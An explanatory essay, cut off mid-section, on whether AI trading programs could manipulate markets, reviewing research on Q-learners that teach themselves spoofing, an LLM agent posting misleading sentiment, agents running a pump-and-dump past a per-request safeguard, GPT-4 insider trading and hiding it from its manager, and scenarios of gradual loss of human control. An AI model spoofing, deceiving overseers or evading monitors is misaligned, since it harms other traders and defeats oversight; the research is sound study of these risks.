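# Could AI systems that run markets and research manipulate markets or elections?

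## Hawking's warning and the ideas needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems place orders on stock exchanges, help scientists with their research and write text that voters read. AI safety, the study of how such systems might cause harm and how people can prevent it, includes the question of whether they could manipulate markets and elections. They might do so because a person told them to, or because manipulation helped achieve a goal their owner had set. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a well-known early statement of this worry in the spring of 2014, in a short newspaper article he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

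The Huffington Post published the article in April as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, and The Independent published a second version, *Stephen Hawking*, in May. *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about superhuman AI then in cinemas, prompted the article, and the four scientists thought it would be a serious mistake to treat the subject as science fiction. They also complained that hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on it. The University of Cambridge (2014) announced the article as a call for more such research. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark had some stake in the matter because all three sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the four institutes they named.

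### What the four scientists claimed

In the best-known sentence of their warning, Hawking and his co-authors wrote that "one can imagine" AI "outsmarting financial markets", beating human researchers at invention and human leaders at manipulation, and building weapons that "we cannot even understand". The sentence follows a passage on machines of superhuman intelligence that repeatedly improve their own design, so it refers to those machines rather than to the software of 2014. They traced the idea of such machines to Irving Good in 1965 and gave no date or probability for any of these outcomes.

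The sentence describes only the weapons as beyond understanding. The broader claim, that markets and research run by AI would also be incomprehensible, is a later reading and needs its own argument, because a chess player can lose to a program and still follow every move afterwards. The sentence also mentions leaders but not elections. Outsmarting a market differs from manipulating it, since a trader who forecasts better than everyone else can profit at their expense without misleading anybody.

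The article's next sentence matters more for the present question. It says that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". A fraudster with an obedient chatbot is a short-term problem, of a kind that police and courts know how to think about. A trading program that finds a fraudulent trick nobody asked for is a problem of the long-term kind. The article places that problem in the far future, but it does not require superhuman intelligence. A fairly simple program can do something its owner never wanted, and do it before the owner can switch it off.

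### Four conditions

The article does not explain how an AI's intelligence would lead to harm. A system that runs part of a market, a laboratory or a campaign can cause harm only if four conditions hold at once. People must have let it make or carry out decisions without approving each one, and its goal must reward changing the outcome. People must also be unable to see what it is doing and unable to stop it in time.

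A program that forecasts tomorrow's wheat price and is scored on accuracy has no way to push the price, and nothing to gain from pushing it, as long as nobody trades on its forecasts. If it is connected to a brokerage account and rewarded for profit, it can raise its score by pushing the price as well as by forecasting well. Whether that leads to lasting damage depends on whether its supervisors can tell from the records what the orders are for. If they can, they will correct the program or switch it off, but otherwise they will see only that the program made a profit.

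People can see harm happening and still fail to stop it. A ten-second crash may be visible but end before anyone acts. A firm may also know that its software is doing harm and keep it running because it has let go the staff who used to do the work.

Two essays by AI safety researchers describe how these conditions might come to hold across a whole economy. Paul Christiano, then at the AI company OpenAI, published *What failure looks like* in 2019. In the first half, he argues that machine learning is good at raising whatever people can measure, such as profit, and much worse at achieving goals that are hard to measure, such as making customers better off. In his scenario, profit and customers' welfare rise together for a while. Later, companies increasingly profit by misleading customers and capturing regulators, while the people who might object take advice from machines with the same fault.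 People lose control gradually. In the second half, Christiano suggests that training might also produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, because behaving well in tests is a good way to gain influence. Such systems could cooperate for years and then fail together during a war or some other shock.

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, emphasized competition. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* ("multipolar" means with many powerful systems, none of them dominant) describes companies that adopt software to advise their managers and then to replace them, because firms that do so beat those that don't. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast for any board or regulator to follow, and production soars. They also use up resources that people need to live. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong,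 they rely on these companies for necessities and cannot shut them down. It hardly matters which company moved first, because any company that held back would have lost its place to another.

Both stories are hypothetical and contain no data, and both can be disputed. One objection to Critch's is that a shareholder with a faithful AI adviser would ask it whether the company was heading for disaster, so the story works only if some system failed its owner. A defender of Critch could reply that knowing may not help if any single firm that stops loses its business to a rival. Christiano's first story depends less on rivalry than on a bad measure of success. Later writers call this kind of slow loss gradual disempowerment.

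### How a system comes to behave as it does

Two kinds of AI matter most for what follows. The first is trained by reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error. The program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Actions that earn more reward become more likely. Designers don't have to show the program a good strategy, and it may find one they did not think of.

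Q-learning is a simple version. The program keeps a table with an entry for each action in each situation, and the entry, written Q, is its current estimate of the total reward that will follow. After every step it corrects one entry:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how far an entry moves at each correction, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. Suppose the entry for "wait" in a quiet market is 10. The program waits, earns 4, and arrives in a situation whose best entry is also 10. With γ at 0.9, the new estimate is 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, and with α at 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 10.3. After many thousands of corrections, the table amounts to a strategy. The formula has no term for how the reward was earned, so profit from a misleading order raises the entry in the same way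 as profit from a good forecast, unless the designer has built the difference into the reward.

A language-model agent works differently. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Developers give the model a goal in ordinary words and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a brokerage account. The model writes out which tool to use and how, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop may repeat for hundreds of steps. A goal stated in ordinary words leaves room for interpretation. For example, "Make as much money as you can for the fund" does not include an instruction to obey the law. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning on such models as well, so the lesson about rewards also applies to them.

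### Orders, prices and the line between influence and manipulation

People trade on an exchange by sending orders. Some orders wait at a stated price, and others trade immediately at the best price available. If sellers are offering 500 shares at £10.00 and another 500 at £10.05, a buyer who wants 800 immediately takes all 500 at £10.00 and 300 at £10.05. This raises the lowest remaining offer to £10.05. Had there been 50,000 shares on offer at £10.00, the purchase would not have moved the price. Traders use "liquidity" to mean how much one can trade quickly without moving the price much.

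Market makers provide much of the liquidity in many markets. They stand ready to buy and sell, and they earn the small gap between their two prices. They risk trading with someone who knows more than they do, so they watch the orders. A run of buying suggests that someone has good news, and the market maker raises both prices. This reaction is sensible, but it allows anyone who can create the appearance of buying to raise the price without any news. Some traders exploit it by spoofing, which means placing orders they intend to cancel so that others believe in demand that isn't there.

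Influence is any effect on an outcome, so every trade and every honest campaign speech has a little. Manipulation is influence that works through false or misleading signals, or by exploiting how others react. A pension fund that splits a large purchase into small pieces hides its plans, but each piece is a real order from a real buyer, and most people would call that ordinary trading. Spoofing is manipulation because its orders give a false signal of supply or demand. In politics, a party that wins votes with accurate figures about hospital waiting times has influenced an election, while one that invents ten thousand online supporters has manipulated it. This definition does not require intent. Many legal definitions do consider what the trader or campaigner meant to do, which is hard to apply to a program that is a table of numbers.

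It still matters a great deal whether a person wanted the manipulation. If a trader tells an agent to spoof, the trader is to blame and the agent is only a tool. If the trader asks only for profit and the system arrives at spoofing by itself, punishing the trader may be fair, but it will not explain the behaviour, and the next careful owner may face the same problem. Evidence that AI systems manipulate markets when told to is therefore not evidence that they do so unprompted. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, seems to have meant the unprompted case when she spoke of AI with objectives "neither completely clear nor fully aligned with society's ultimate goals". In the same remarks, which appear in The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, she asked whether AI used in trading might bring "sophisticated forms of manipulation", but she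 did not claim to have seen it.

People can pose the same problem, as human traders with badly designed bonuses have shown. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, argued in November 2026 that finance may be entering a "new age of delegation" but that the risk of an agent having different aims from its principal is an old one, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

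### How much firms delegate today

The most detailed recent figures on delegation in finance are British. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

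Firms mostly used these agents for advice. Some 80% had agents that supported decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval only for certain actions. Firms could apparently report more than one kind. Only 2% of firms, or about two, had agents with broad autonomy, which could start and finish a task with little human involvement. Even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

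Those percentages count firms, which differ enormously in size. The ten respondents with the most weight in the sample held 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of those that firms rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If one of those ten handed its trading desk to agents, it would affect the market far more than the 2% figure would suggest. The law firm also highlighted figures relevant to whether people can see what a system is doing: 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding of the AI they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for AI from outside suppliers. DIGIT noted that only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

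The sample is not a reliable guide to British finance as a whole. The regulators described their results as evidence about participating firms, and firms proud of their AI may have been more likely to respond. The rise in the share of firms using any AI, from 75% to 86% in two years, is also hard to interpret. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) drew on 118 firms, and both the mix of firms and the scope of the questions have changed since.

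The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a wider and looser survey, gives a larger number, with 52% of 352 financial firms reporting active adoption of "agentic" AI. Reuters (2026) described this as systems that plan, reason and carry out tasks with limited human oversight. The 52% is made up of the 29% of all firms that were still running pilots and the 23% that had got further. The survey ran worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026, and participation was voluntary. The researchers screened the replies for consistency but did not independently verify them. Fintechs, the younger technology-based firms, made up 203 of the 352 and reported more use of agents than traditional institutions did (57% against 45%). The survey is decent evidence that agents have spread well beyond a few big banks, but it gives little indication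 of how much authority they have. The most common uses of AI in it were internal ones such as process automation.

The two groups of firms were assembled so differently that comparing 52% with 80% doesn't show that Britain is ahead. Hong Kong's securities regulator obtained lower figures from a narrower group of 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in the city. In July and August 2026, 30% used agents and 25% were piloting them. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reported that some of the uses were related to trading. Firms in all these places are moving in the same direction, which the FCA's *The Mills Review* described in July as a move from systems that recommend actions to systems "empowered and trained to take them".

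None of these figures measures how much trading is already automated. Algorithms were placing orders without a person's approval long before people talked about AI agents, and a bank can truthfully report that no agent executes its trades even though an older program does so all day. Since traders already delegate decisions to programs, the open question is what a program with a profit goal learns to do with that control.

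## How one trading algorithm can learn to manipulate prices

Spoofing is a form of price manipulation that needs only ordinary orders. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares, and the highest bid for them is $20.00. An immediate sale would bring in $20,000. Instead, the trader places bids for 20,000 shares at $19.99 without intending to buy any. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand, expect the price to rise, and raise their own bids by 5 cents. The trader sells them the 1,000 shares at $20.05 and cancels the false bids. The trader makes an extra $50 at the buyers' expense, because the price falls back once the false demand is gone.

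Placing false bids is also risky, because if a large seller turns up before the trader cancels them, the trader may end up owning 20,000 unwanted shares. The trader therefore places them just below the best price, where everyone can see them but other people's bids trade first.

### What the table of numbers learns

A Q-learning program can learn the same sequence without anyone describing it, using only the correction rule given earlier. After each step, the rule moves one entry part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best entry for the next state.

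In this example, the learning rate α is 0.1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, every entry starts at zero, and the reward is whatever the program makes beyond the $20,000 it could have had immediately. Placing the large bids costs $1 in fees. While learning, the program sometimes acts at random, and one day it happens to place the bids. The fee lowers the entry for that action to −0.1. Other traders raise their prices, the program happens to sell, and the entry for selling in this new situation rises to 5, a tenth of the $50 gain.

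The next time the program places the bids, the update rule also counts the 5 now recorded for the sale that follows. The entry for placing the bids moves a tenth of the way from −0.1 towards −1 + 0.9 × 5, or 3.5, and so rises to 0.26. The entry for an immediate sale is still zero, so the program now ranks placing the bids higher. With enough repetition, the entries approach 44 for placing the bids and 50 for the sale that follows.

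The algorithm learns to cancel in the same way. If it leaves its bids standing, somebody eventually sells to it, and it holds the shares while the price falls back. Those losses lower the table's entry for leaving the bids in place until it is below the entry for cancelling. The finished table favours placing bids, then selling, then cancelling the bids, although nothing in it represents what other traders believe.

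This small example assumes that the false bids always work and that the program finds the right sequence early by chance. Researchers have relaxed those assumptions to different degrees.

### From an incentive to a discovery

An early model showed only that the incentive to manipulate exists. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) represented a rising market as a small grid, where each square was a different holding of two contracts. The trader bought and sold to move towards a target square, but a shortage of willing sellers blocked one route. The trader could trade honestly or use manipulative trades, such as spoofing, to shift the blockage. From one starting square, a spoofer reached the target in two moves instead of the four an honest trader needed. When honest and manipulative moves cost the same, spoofing was among the best choices in most squares.

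The researchers then raised the cost of each manipulative move from 1 to 4.53, as a fine would, and only honest moves remained optimal. Making spoofing unreliable worked less well. Even when it shifted the blockage only one time in ten, it was still optimal in some squares. However, no algorithm in this study had to discover spoofing. The researchers included it among the available moves and calculated the best strategy from a complete description of the market, without any trial and error.

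David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) gave its trading algorithm no ready-made option to spoof. Byrd, a computer scientist at Bowdoin College, built a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders. Five hundred bid at random around a private estimate of the share's value, and another 500 traded whenever the price strayed from their estimate. The remaining ten were fast traders that predicted the next price move from the balance of buy and sell orders, and only these ten could be fooled by a spoof.

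Byrd's Q-learning program had six actions: buy at once, bid slightly below the market, sell everything, cancel all orders, refresh its bids, or do nothing. None of these is manipulative by itself. Its inputs were a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares or had orders waiting. Its reward was the profit or loss on each completed trade, less a small charge for every message to the exchange. Byrd trained it for ten simulated days and measured its behaviour over ten more.

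He judged what it had learned using a detector, a neural network that scored a trader's last twenty actions from 0 to 1 by how much they resembled spoofing. He had trained the detector on examples from a spoofing strategy he wrote by hand. The results below are averages over simulated days.

| Trading program | Profit | Spoofing score | Result for traders who read the order book |
|---|---|---|---|
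| Hand-written honest strategy | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learner that could only buy, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Hand-written spoofing strategy | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learner with all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reduced rewards for spoofing | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Learner steered away from spoofing actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

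The learner with all six actions discovered spoofing by itself and earned more than Byrd's own spoofing strategy, although its only assigned goal was profit. But Byrd had written his strategy using the same six actions and much of the same information, so the program only had to put suitable actions in the right order. A program with thousands of possible actions would have many more combinations to search.

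### Training the behaviour away

The last two rows of the table come from Byrd's attempts to stop the spoofing. In one, he multiplied the reward for a profitable trade by one minus the detector's score, so a $50 profit that followed a sequence scoring 0.9 counted as $5. In the other, he left the rewards alone and changed how the program chose its actions. Before each step, the software added each possible action to the program's recent history, used the detector to score the resulting sequence, and made the program less likely to choose actions that would complete a spoof.

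Both methods cut the score by more than 90%. They also eliminated the unrestricted learner's rare but enormous losses, which probably occurred on days when someone traded against its false bids.

It is less clear that the programs stopped manipulating prices. They still earned around forty times as much as the honest strategies, and the traders who read the order book still lost more than $80,000, compared with less than $2,000 when they faced an honest program. Because the same traders lost money, some of the profit seems to have come from a milder form of spoofing that the detector did not recognise, though the programs may have found a legitimate strategy that the simpler ones did not use. Byrd accepts that the method can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises, and his detector was trained on one style of spoofing in one simulated market.

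### A test against Nasdaq data

Simulated traders may be easier to fool than real ones. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas therefore worked out what conditions a market must meet for a program to learn to spoof it, then checked those conditions on a real exchange.

The researchers considered a market maker who leaves every decision to a learning program. The program receives the number of shares it holds and whether the order book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. The researchers measured this tilt as (B − A) / (B + A), where B is the number of shares that buyers want at the best price and A is the number that sellers offer. The book counts as buy-heavy when the result is above one third, which means that B is more than twice A. The program can place a small order, place a large one that expires before its next decision, trade immediately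 or wait. Spoofing is again a sequence, such as a large buy order followed by a sell order. The reward is trading profit minus a penalty that grows with the square of the shares held, and the owner sets the severity of the penalty.

The researchers calculated the most profitable strategy so that their result would apply to any program that learns well enough to find it. They proved that, for some range of penalties, this strategy includes spoofing if an order's chance of trading depends on the book's tilt in a particular way. A sell order must become more likely to trade as the book moves from sell-heavy to buy-heavy, and in a buy-heavy book it must be more likely to trade than a buy order. The mirror image must hold for buy orders.

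Nasdaq data from April 2023 met these conditions for all six stocks in the study: Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla. In Apple shares, for example, a sell order at the best price had a 10.5% chance of trading within one second when the order book held more sell orders than buy orders, and 19.1% when it held more buy orders. The conditions held whether the program made decisions every five seconds, every second or every half second.

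The owner's settings also affect whether the program spoofs. A severe enough penalty for holding shares prevents spoofing, because the program would be penalized too heavily when a false order accidentally traded. A smaller gap between buying and selling prices also makes spoofing less attractive. In some cases, the program did better if its large order did trade, because it could buy shares cheaply and then sell them quickly into the buy-heavy market it had created. A rule against orders that a trader intends to cancel might not cover this case.

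The Nasdaq figures do not show that a false bid would have the same effect as real demand. Cartea and colleagues estimated the chances of trading by inserting imaginary one-share orders into the historical record, which shows that sell orders trade faster when many people want to buy. The basic model also assumes that a large order always tilts the order book in the program's favor. When the researchers allowed for large orders that failed to do this, most of the stocks still met the conditions if the orders worked often enough, with the minimum success rate between half and four fifths. For Cisco and Intel, the orders had to work at least four fifths of the time, and almost always at some decision speeds.

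### When the program can also write

Prices respond to words as well as orders. In a pump and dump, someone who owns a share talks it up, waits for others to buy and then sells to them. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) tested whether a program that controlled a language model could learn to do something similar.

About every 30 seconds, the program chose how many shares to buy or sell and picked a number between −1 and 1. That number set the tone of a social media post that a small language model then wrote about the stock. A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute, bought when they were mostly positive and sold when they were mostly negative. Both traded in a simulation that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund over five days. The learning program's only reward was the change in the value of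 its portfolio, and it had no information about what the tone number did.

With posting switched on, the program's average profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Across all nine, it rose from about $533 to $803. The trader who read the posts lost 14% more than before. Byrd concluded that the program had learned to use its posts to push the other trader in a direction that made the program money. The posts were also unreliable. One accused unnamed traders of running a pump and dump and described a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened.

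This is weaker evidence than the spoofing experiment. Profits varied so much between runs that chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two averages by about $200, on a rough calculation from Byrd's published figures, and the observed difference was $270. Byrd also measured profits on the same hour of trading that the program had practised on. The other trader could not learn to stop relying on the posts, however much it lost. Byrd proposes replacing it with one that learns, which might show how much manipulation it takes before traders stop responding to the posts.

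Language-model agents can carry out longer schemes. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents, all running on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, on a simulated cryptocurrency exchange. They tested whether a safeguard that examines one financial request at a time would contain a scheme spread over many requests and several agents. The safeguard was another language model, which allowed, flagged or blocked each request. Flagging a request did not stop it, and the safeguard had no power over messages.

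In the run the researchers describe in most detail, an agent with a large fortune created a token called MOON and kept about 35 million of them. It privately asked a second agent to promote the token. The promoter told everyone to expect three to five times their money while privately planning to sell within a few rounds. A third agent, playing a small investor, bought 1.8 million tokens and cited the promoter's advice. The safeguard blocked the organisers' first attempts to sell. The creator kept its tokens and tried again much later, and the safeguard blocked four more sales in rounds 49 to 52. In round 53 it flagged a request without blocking it, and by the end of that round the creator had no tokens left.

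Across the four runs with the safeguard on, it classed 2,878 requests as suspicious and blocked 503. It blocked 46% of those it classed as pump and dump but only 11% of those it classed as coordinated manipulation, which is harder to recognise from one request. These are the safeguard's own labels, so we can't tell from them how often it was right. Li and colleagues also gave it limited information, without the other agents' messages, and it might have done better with more.

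The scheme came from the agents' instructions, which directed the wealthy agent to launch a token, recruit the promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit, and even suggested the name MOON. The experiment is therefore an example of deliberate misuse. It shows that agents can fill in the details of a fraud that a person has outlined, and that checking each step separately is a poor way to detect the fraud.

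An older test came closer to showing misconduct that nobody had requested. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a stock trader at a simulated company. They put the model under pressure to perform and gave it a tip about a merger that was not yet public. The model had been told that management disapproved of trading on such tips, but it did so anyway and hid the reason from its manager. Insider trading exploits true information and need not send the market a false signal, so this was not price manipulation. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may behave better or worse.

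### Would it work on a real exchange?

Real traders do react to false orders, so the simulations seem sound on this point. Byrd notes that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one with a record settlement of $920 million. Cartea and colleagues cite research on the Korea Exchange in which spoofers made substantial extra profits, and a Dutch survey in which trading firms named the balance of orders as a key input to their algorithms.

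The simulations are less realistic about how traders respond to losses. The fast traders in Byrd's 2022 market lost hundreds of thousands of dollars but kept reading the order book in the same way. A real firm with such losses would change its software or stop trading, and the spoofer's profits would shrink. Byrd's 2025 simulation also left out fixed trading charges, and such omissions may be common. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies of language-model trading agents in tests where the agents' trades counted, of which only 47 reported explicit transaction costs.

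A trading program learns partly by acting at random, which is expensive on a real exchange, so Cartea and colleagues expect firms to do most or all of the training offline. If a firm trains the program by replaying old prices, the recorded traders can't respond to a false bid, so spoofing earns nothing and training doesn't encourage it. In a more realistic simulator, where traders do respond, spoofing can be profitable, so the program can learn it. Firms have a good reason to want such a simulator, since a program that ignores the effect of its own orders will misjudge what large trades cost.

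Surveillance may deter the firm without affecting what the program learns. According to Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), spoofing is very hard to detect among the vast number of order changes, although authorities have successfully prosecuted many traders. Researchers are developing better tools. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) trained a network to predict price movements from the size and position of new orders, aiming to detect spoofing on cryptocurrency exchanges as it happens. But a penalty can change a Q-table only if it enters the reward. The 2015 model imposed a fine with every manipulative move, whereas a real fine may reach the company years later, after the program has finished learning. It will affect what the program learns only if managers anticipate it and build it into the training.

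None of these studies documents a program that taught itself to manipulate a real market. The learning programs ran in simulations, and the Nasdaq test applied a mathematical model to old data. A real case would also be hard to prove from trading records alone, because spoofing that a program taught itself and spoofing that a trader ordered can leave the same trail of bids, sales and cancellations. Investigators would need the firm's instructions and training records to tell them apart.

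## How several algorithms can push prices without an agreement

Several programs that trade on the same news can keep a price away from its competitive level by each trading less than they would if they competed hard. Unlike spoofing, this does not require fooling other traders. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors earn more than competition would allow, without an agreement, because each would react if another started competing harder. Researchers disagree about whether learning programs collude in this way or earn the same profits for some other reason.

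### What two informed traders gain by holding back

Much of the research on trading uses a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. A few informed traders know what an asset will turn out to be worth. Call v the difference between that value and what everyone else expects. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the news, and their orders add up to a random number. A market maker sees only the total of all orders, so it cannot tell news from chance, and it moves the price in proportion to the total:

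p = λ × total orders

Here p is the change in the price, and λ (lambda) is how far the price moves for each unit ordered. An informed trader who orders x units earns (v − p) × x. A trader who orders more earns the margin v − p on more units, but also pushes the price towards the true value, which shrinks the margin for every informed trader.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, give the formulas for two informed traders who face a fixed λ of 0.471. That is the level at which the market maker breaks even when the two compete and the random orders vary as much as the value does. To put this into money, suppose that every 1,000 shares ordered move the price by about 47p, and that traders A and B both learn that a share is worth £1 more than other people think. On average, the results are:

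| | A orders | B orders | Price rises by | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 707 | 707 | 67p | £236 | £236 |
| Both hold back as a cartel | 530 | 530 | 50p | £265 | £265 |
| A alone breaks the cartel | 795 | 530 | 63p | £298 | £199 |

When A and B compete, each orders 0.71 units for every unit of value, and neither can gain by changing its order alone. In a cartel, each orders 0.53 units and earns one-eighth more profit than it would by competing. But A can then raise its order to about 0.80 and earn roughly 12% more than its cartel profit. B then earns less than it would have by competing, so it has good reason to stop restricting its own order.

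A cartel therefore needs a punishment. If B responded to A's larger order by competing permanently, A would gain £33 once and lose about £29 in every later period. By Tran and Yu's formula, that threat is enough to keep A in the cartel if A values a pound earned next period at 53p or more today.

B must also detect that A has cheated, but in this market B can see the price and not A's order. A's extra shares raise the price by only 12.5p, while the random orders typically move it 47p up or down. If B punished every suspicious rise, it would mostly be responding to random orders rather than to cheating.

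Holding back makes the price a worse guide to the share's value, because the price reflects only half of the good news instead of two thirds. It is not manipulation in the way that spoofing is, since neither trader has sent a false signal. With λ fixed, the cartel's extra profit comes from the market maker. A real market maker would eventually change λ in response.

### Two reasons why learning programs hold back

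In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs. Each program received the asset's current value and its price and value from the previous period. Its reward was the profit on its own trades. The programs could not send each other messages and had no information about whom they were trading against.

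The economists also made two changes to Kyle's market. First, they added a large group of investors who ignore the news and buy more when the price is low, such as pension funds that plan to hold an asset to the end. Second, they penalized the market maker for holding unsold stock, so its prices no longer depended only on its best guess of the asset's value.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times with two programs, which could each choose among 15 order sizes. Each run continued until neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. Across a wide range of markets, the programs earned higher profits than they would have under competition, for one of two reasons.

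The first mechanism operates when there is little noise and many investors ignore the news. While the programs are still acting mostly at random, large orders earn the most. Later, both programs regularly place large orders, the price moves strongly with the news, and the estimated value of a large order falls to its competitive level. Both still experiment occasionally, and they learn that small orders do better after a moderate price move. If both then order little, the next price move is also moderate, and the pattern repeats. After a strong price move, large orders still have the higher estimated value, so both programs trade aggressively for a while. If one program places a large order while the other orders little, it causes a strong price move and then loses money in the aggressive trading that follows.

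Edward Green and Robert Porter described such a price trigger in 1984 for companies run by people. In the simulations, each program has learned which response is profitable after a strong price move. Together, these responses penalize cheating, although no program intends to punish the other. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

They call the second route "artificial stupidity". It operates in noisy markets and in markets with few inattentive investors. The programs learn from bad luck to avoid large orders, which increase both gains and losses. In the example above, suppose the noise traders buy 2,000 shares just as A and B are buying. The price overshoots the true value, and A and B each lose £431 if both placed competitive orders but only £235 if both placed the smaller cartel orders. If the noise traders had sold 2,000 shares instead, A and B would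 each have gained £902 with competitive orders or £765 with cartel orders.

Q-learning corrects overestimates better than underestimates. After a lucky result, the table's estimate for a large order is too high, so the program keeps placing large orders and later results bring the estimate down. After an unlucky result, the estimate is too low and the program stops placing large orders, so it gets no new results to correct the estimate. Over time both programs drift towards small orders and earn cartel-like profits, although neither responds to what the other does.

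The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a price trigger supports the profits, more noise should reduce them, and programs that give more weight to future profits should earn more. If the programs learned the wrong lesson from bad luck and never unlearned it, more noise should increase profits, and the weight given to future profits should hardly matter. Dou and colleagues found both patterns, each in the markets where they expected it. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank, Goldstein adds that profits were well above competitive levels when noise was low or high, but not in between.

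In a Bloomberg Law column, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion". He counted 322 uses of it and its variants and asked how traders could have a secret agreement without an agreement. Dou and colleagues do not require an agreement. They count an outcome as collusive if traders earn more by holding back than they would in competition, and if any one of them could gain for one period, at the others' expense, by no longer holding back. Brown's objection is weak against the price trigger, where cheating brings a penalty, but stronger against the second route, because two gamblers who each became cautious after losing a large bet have not colluded in any ordinary sense. People who trade with the algorithms may be equally badly off in both cases, but a regulator would need a different remedy for the second.

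All the programs in the main experiments used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this helps collusion but is not essential. They argue that trading firms might all choose to keep using basic algorithms, since one firm's upgrade would start a race that left them all with minimal profits. This is hard to accept, because a firm that expected to stay ahead of its rivals for six months would have good reason to upgrade, and an agreement not to upgrade would itself need enforcing. The work is still under review. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the July 2025 version, does not send its working papers to referees, and the *American Economic Review* had asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit the paper.

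### Inflating a price together

Programs that hold back make a price move too little. The same three economists have also studied programs that make it move too much, in work that Dou (2026) presented as *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. These programs plan by estimating how today's order will change the situation they face tomorrow, whereas an ordinary Q-learner only reacts to the results of past orders.

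In this market, trend-followers buy after a price rises and sell after it falls, while arbitrageurs trade against mistaken prices, but only up to a limit. Suppose good news adds £1 to the value of a £100 share. The programs buy heavily at the same time and push the price to £102. The trend-followers then buy too, which takes the price to £104. The programs sell to them, and the price falls back to £101. This is manipulation because the programs profited by exploiting how other people react, even though every order was real and the news was true.

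Such a scheme is harder to sustain than a cartel whose members hold back. Once the price is far above the true value, each program would do best to sell before the others, and if all of them expect that, the plan fails. The others also have little chance to punish a program that doesn't join in the buying, because no large bubble forms without it. According to Dou, the programs nevertheless learned a compound version of the price trigger and coordinated their buying and selling without communicating. When trend-followers had a strong influence on prices, the programs settled on strategies that destabilised the market. In slides on the work, Goldstein (2026) describes the end of such an episode as a "crash-like reversal".

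People also exploit trend-followers in this way. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) traces the idea to De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, who showed that rational speculators may amplify the swings that trend-followers cause. The paper derives a similar result for learning programs that trade against an automated market maker, so the incentive does not depend on one simulation. It is less certain whether programs would coordinate well enough to act on that incentive, and Goldstein described both of his papers with Dou and Ji as work in progress. A useful test would be to make one program sell early and see whether the others respond in a way that costs it money.

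### What happens when one trader is made to cheat

Tran and Yu, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, built a test of this kind for simpler markets. They copy a running simulation, including every agent's memory and all the random numbers still to come. In the copy, they force one agent to cheat for a single period, then let both versions continue. Apart from small inconsistencies in how language models run, any later difference in the rival's behaviour must come from the cheating.

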